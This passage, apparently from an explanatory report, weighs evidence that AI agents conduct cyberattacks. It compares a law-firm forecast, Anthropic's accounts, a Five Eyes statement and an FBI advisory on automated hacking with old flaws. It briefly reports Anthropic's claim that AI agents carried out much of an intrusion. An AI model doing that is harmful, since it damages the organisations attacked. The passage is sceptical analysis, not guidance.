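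*Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, agrees with Anthropic about the direction of change, but it is mostly a forecast. It notes that AI had already made intrusions more efficient, for example by helping attackers identify weaknesses. That is a more modest claim than Anthropic's accounts of agents carrying out much of an attack.

CyberScoop reports that the statement also doesn't cite any secret sources or methods for its conclusion. The agencies may have had evidence they couldn't publish, but readers can't assume so. AI companies share intelligence with governments, so some of the agencies' concern could have come from Anthropic.

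An advisory from 8 October shows how much automation is possible with older methods. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), written with nine other agencies, describes attackers who stole data from organisations around the world. They combined automated scanners and large networks of hijacked devices with hands-on hacking. The eight flaws it lists at the start have identifiers from 2014 to 2023, and the executive summary doesn't mention AI.

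The agencies may have missed some AI use, since investigators examining a victim's network can't see how an attacker wrote a script or chose a target. But the campaign shows that attackers can work on a global scale by using scanners and exploiting old flaws, so speed and scale alone aren't enough to identify an AI agent.
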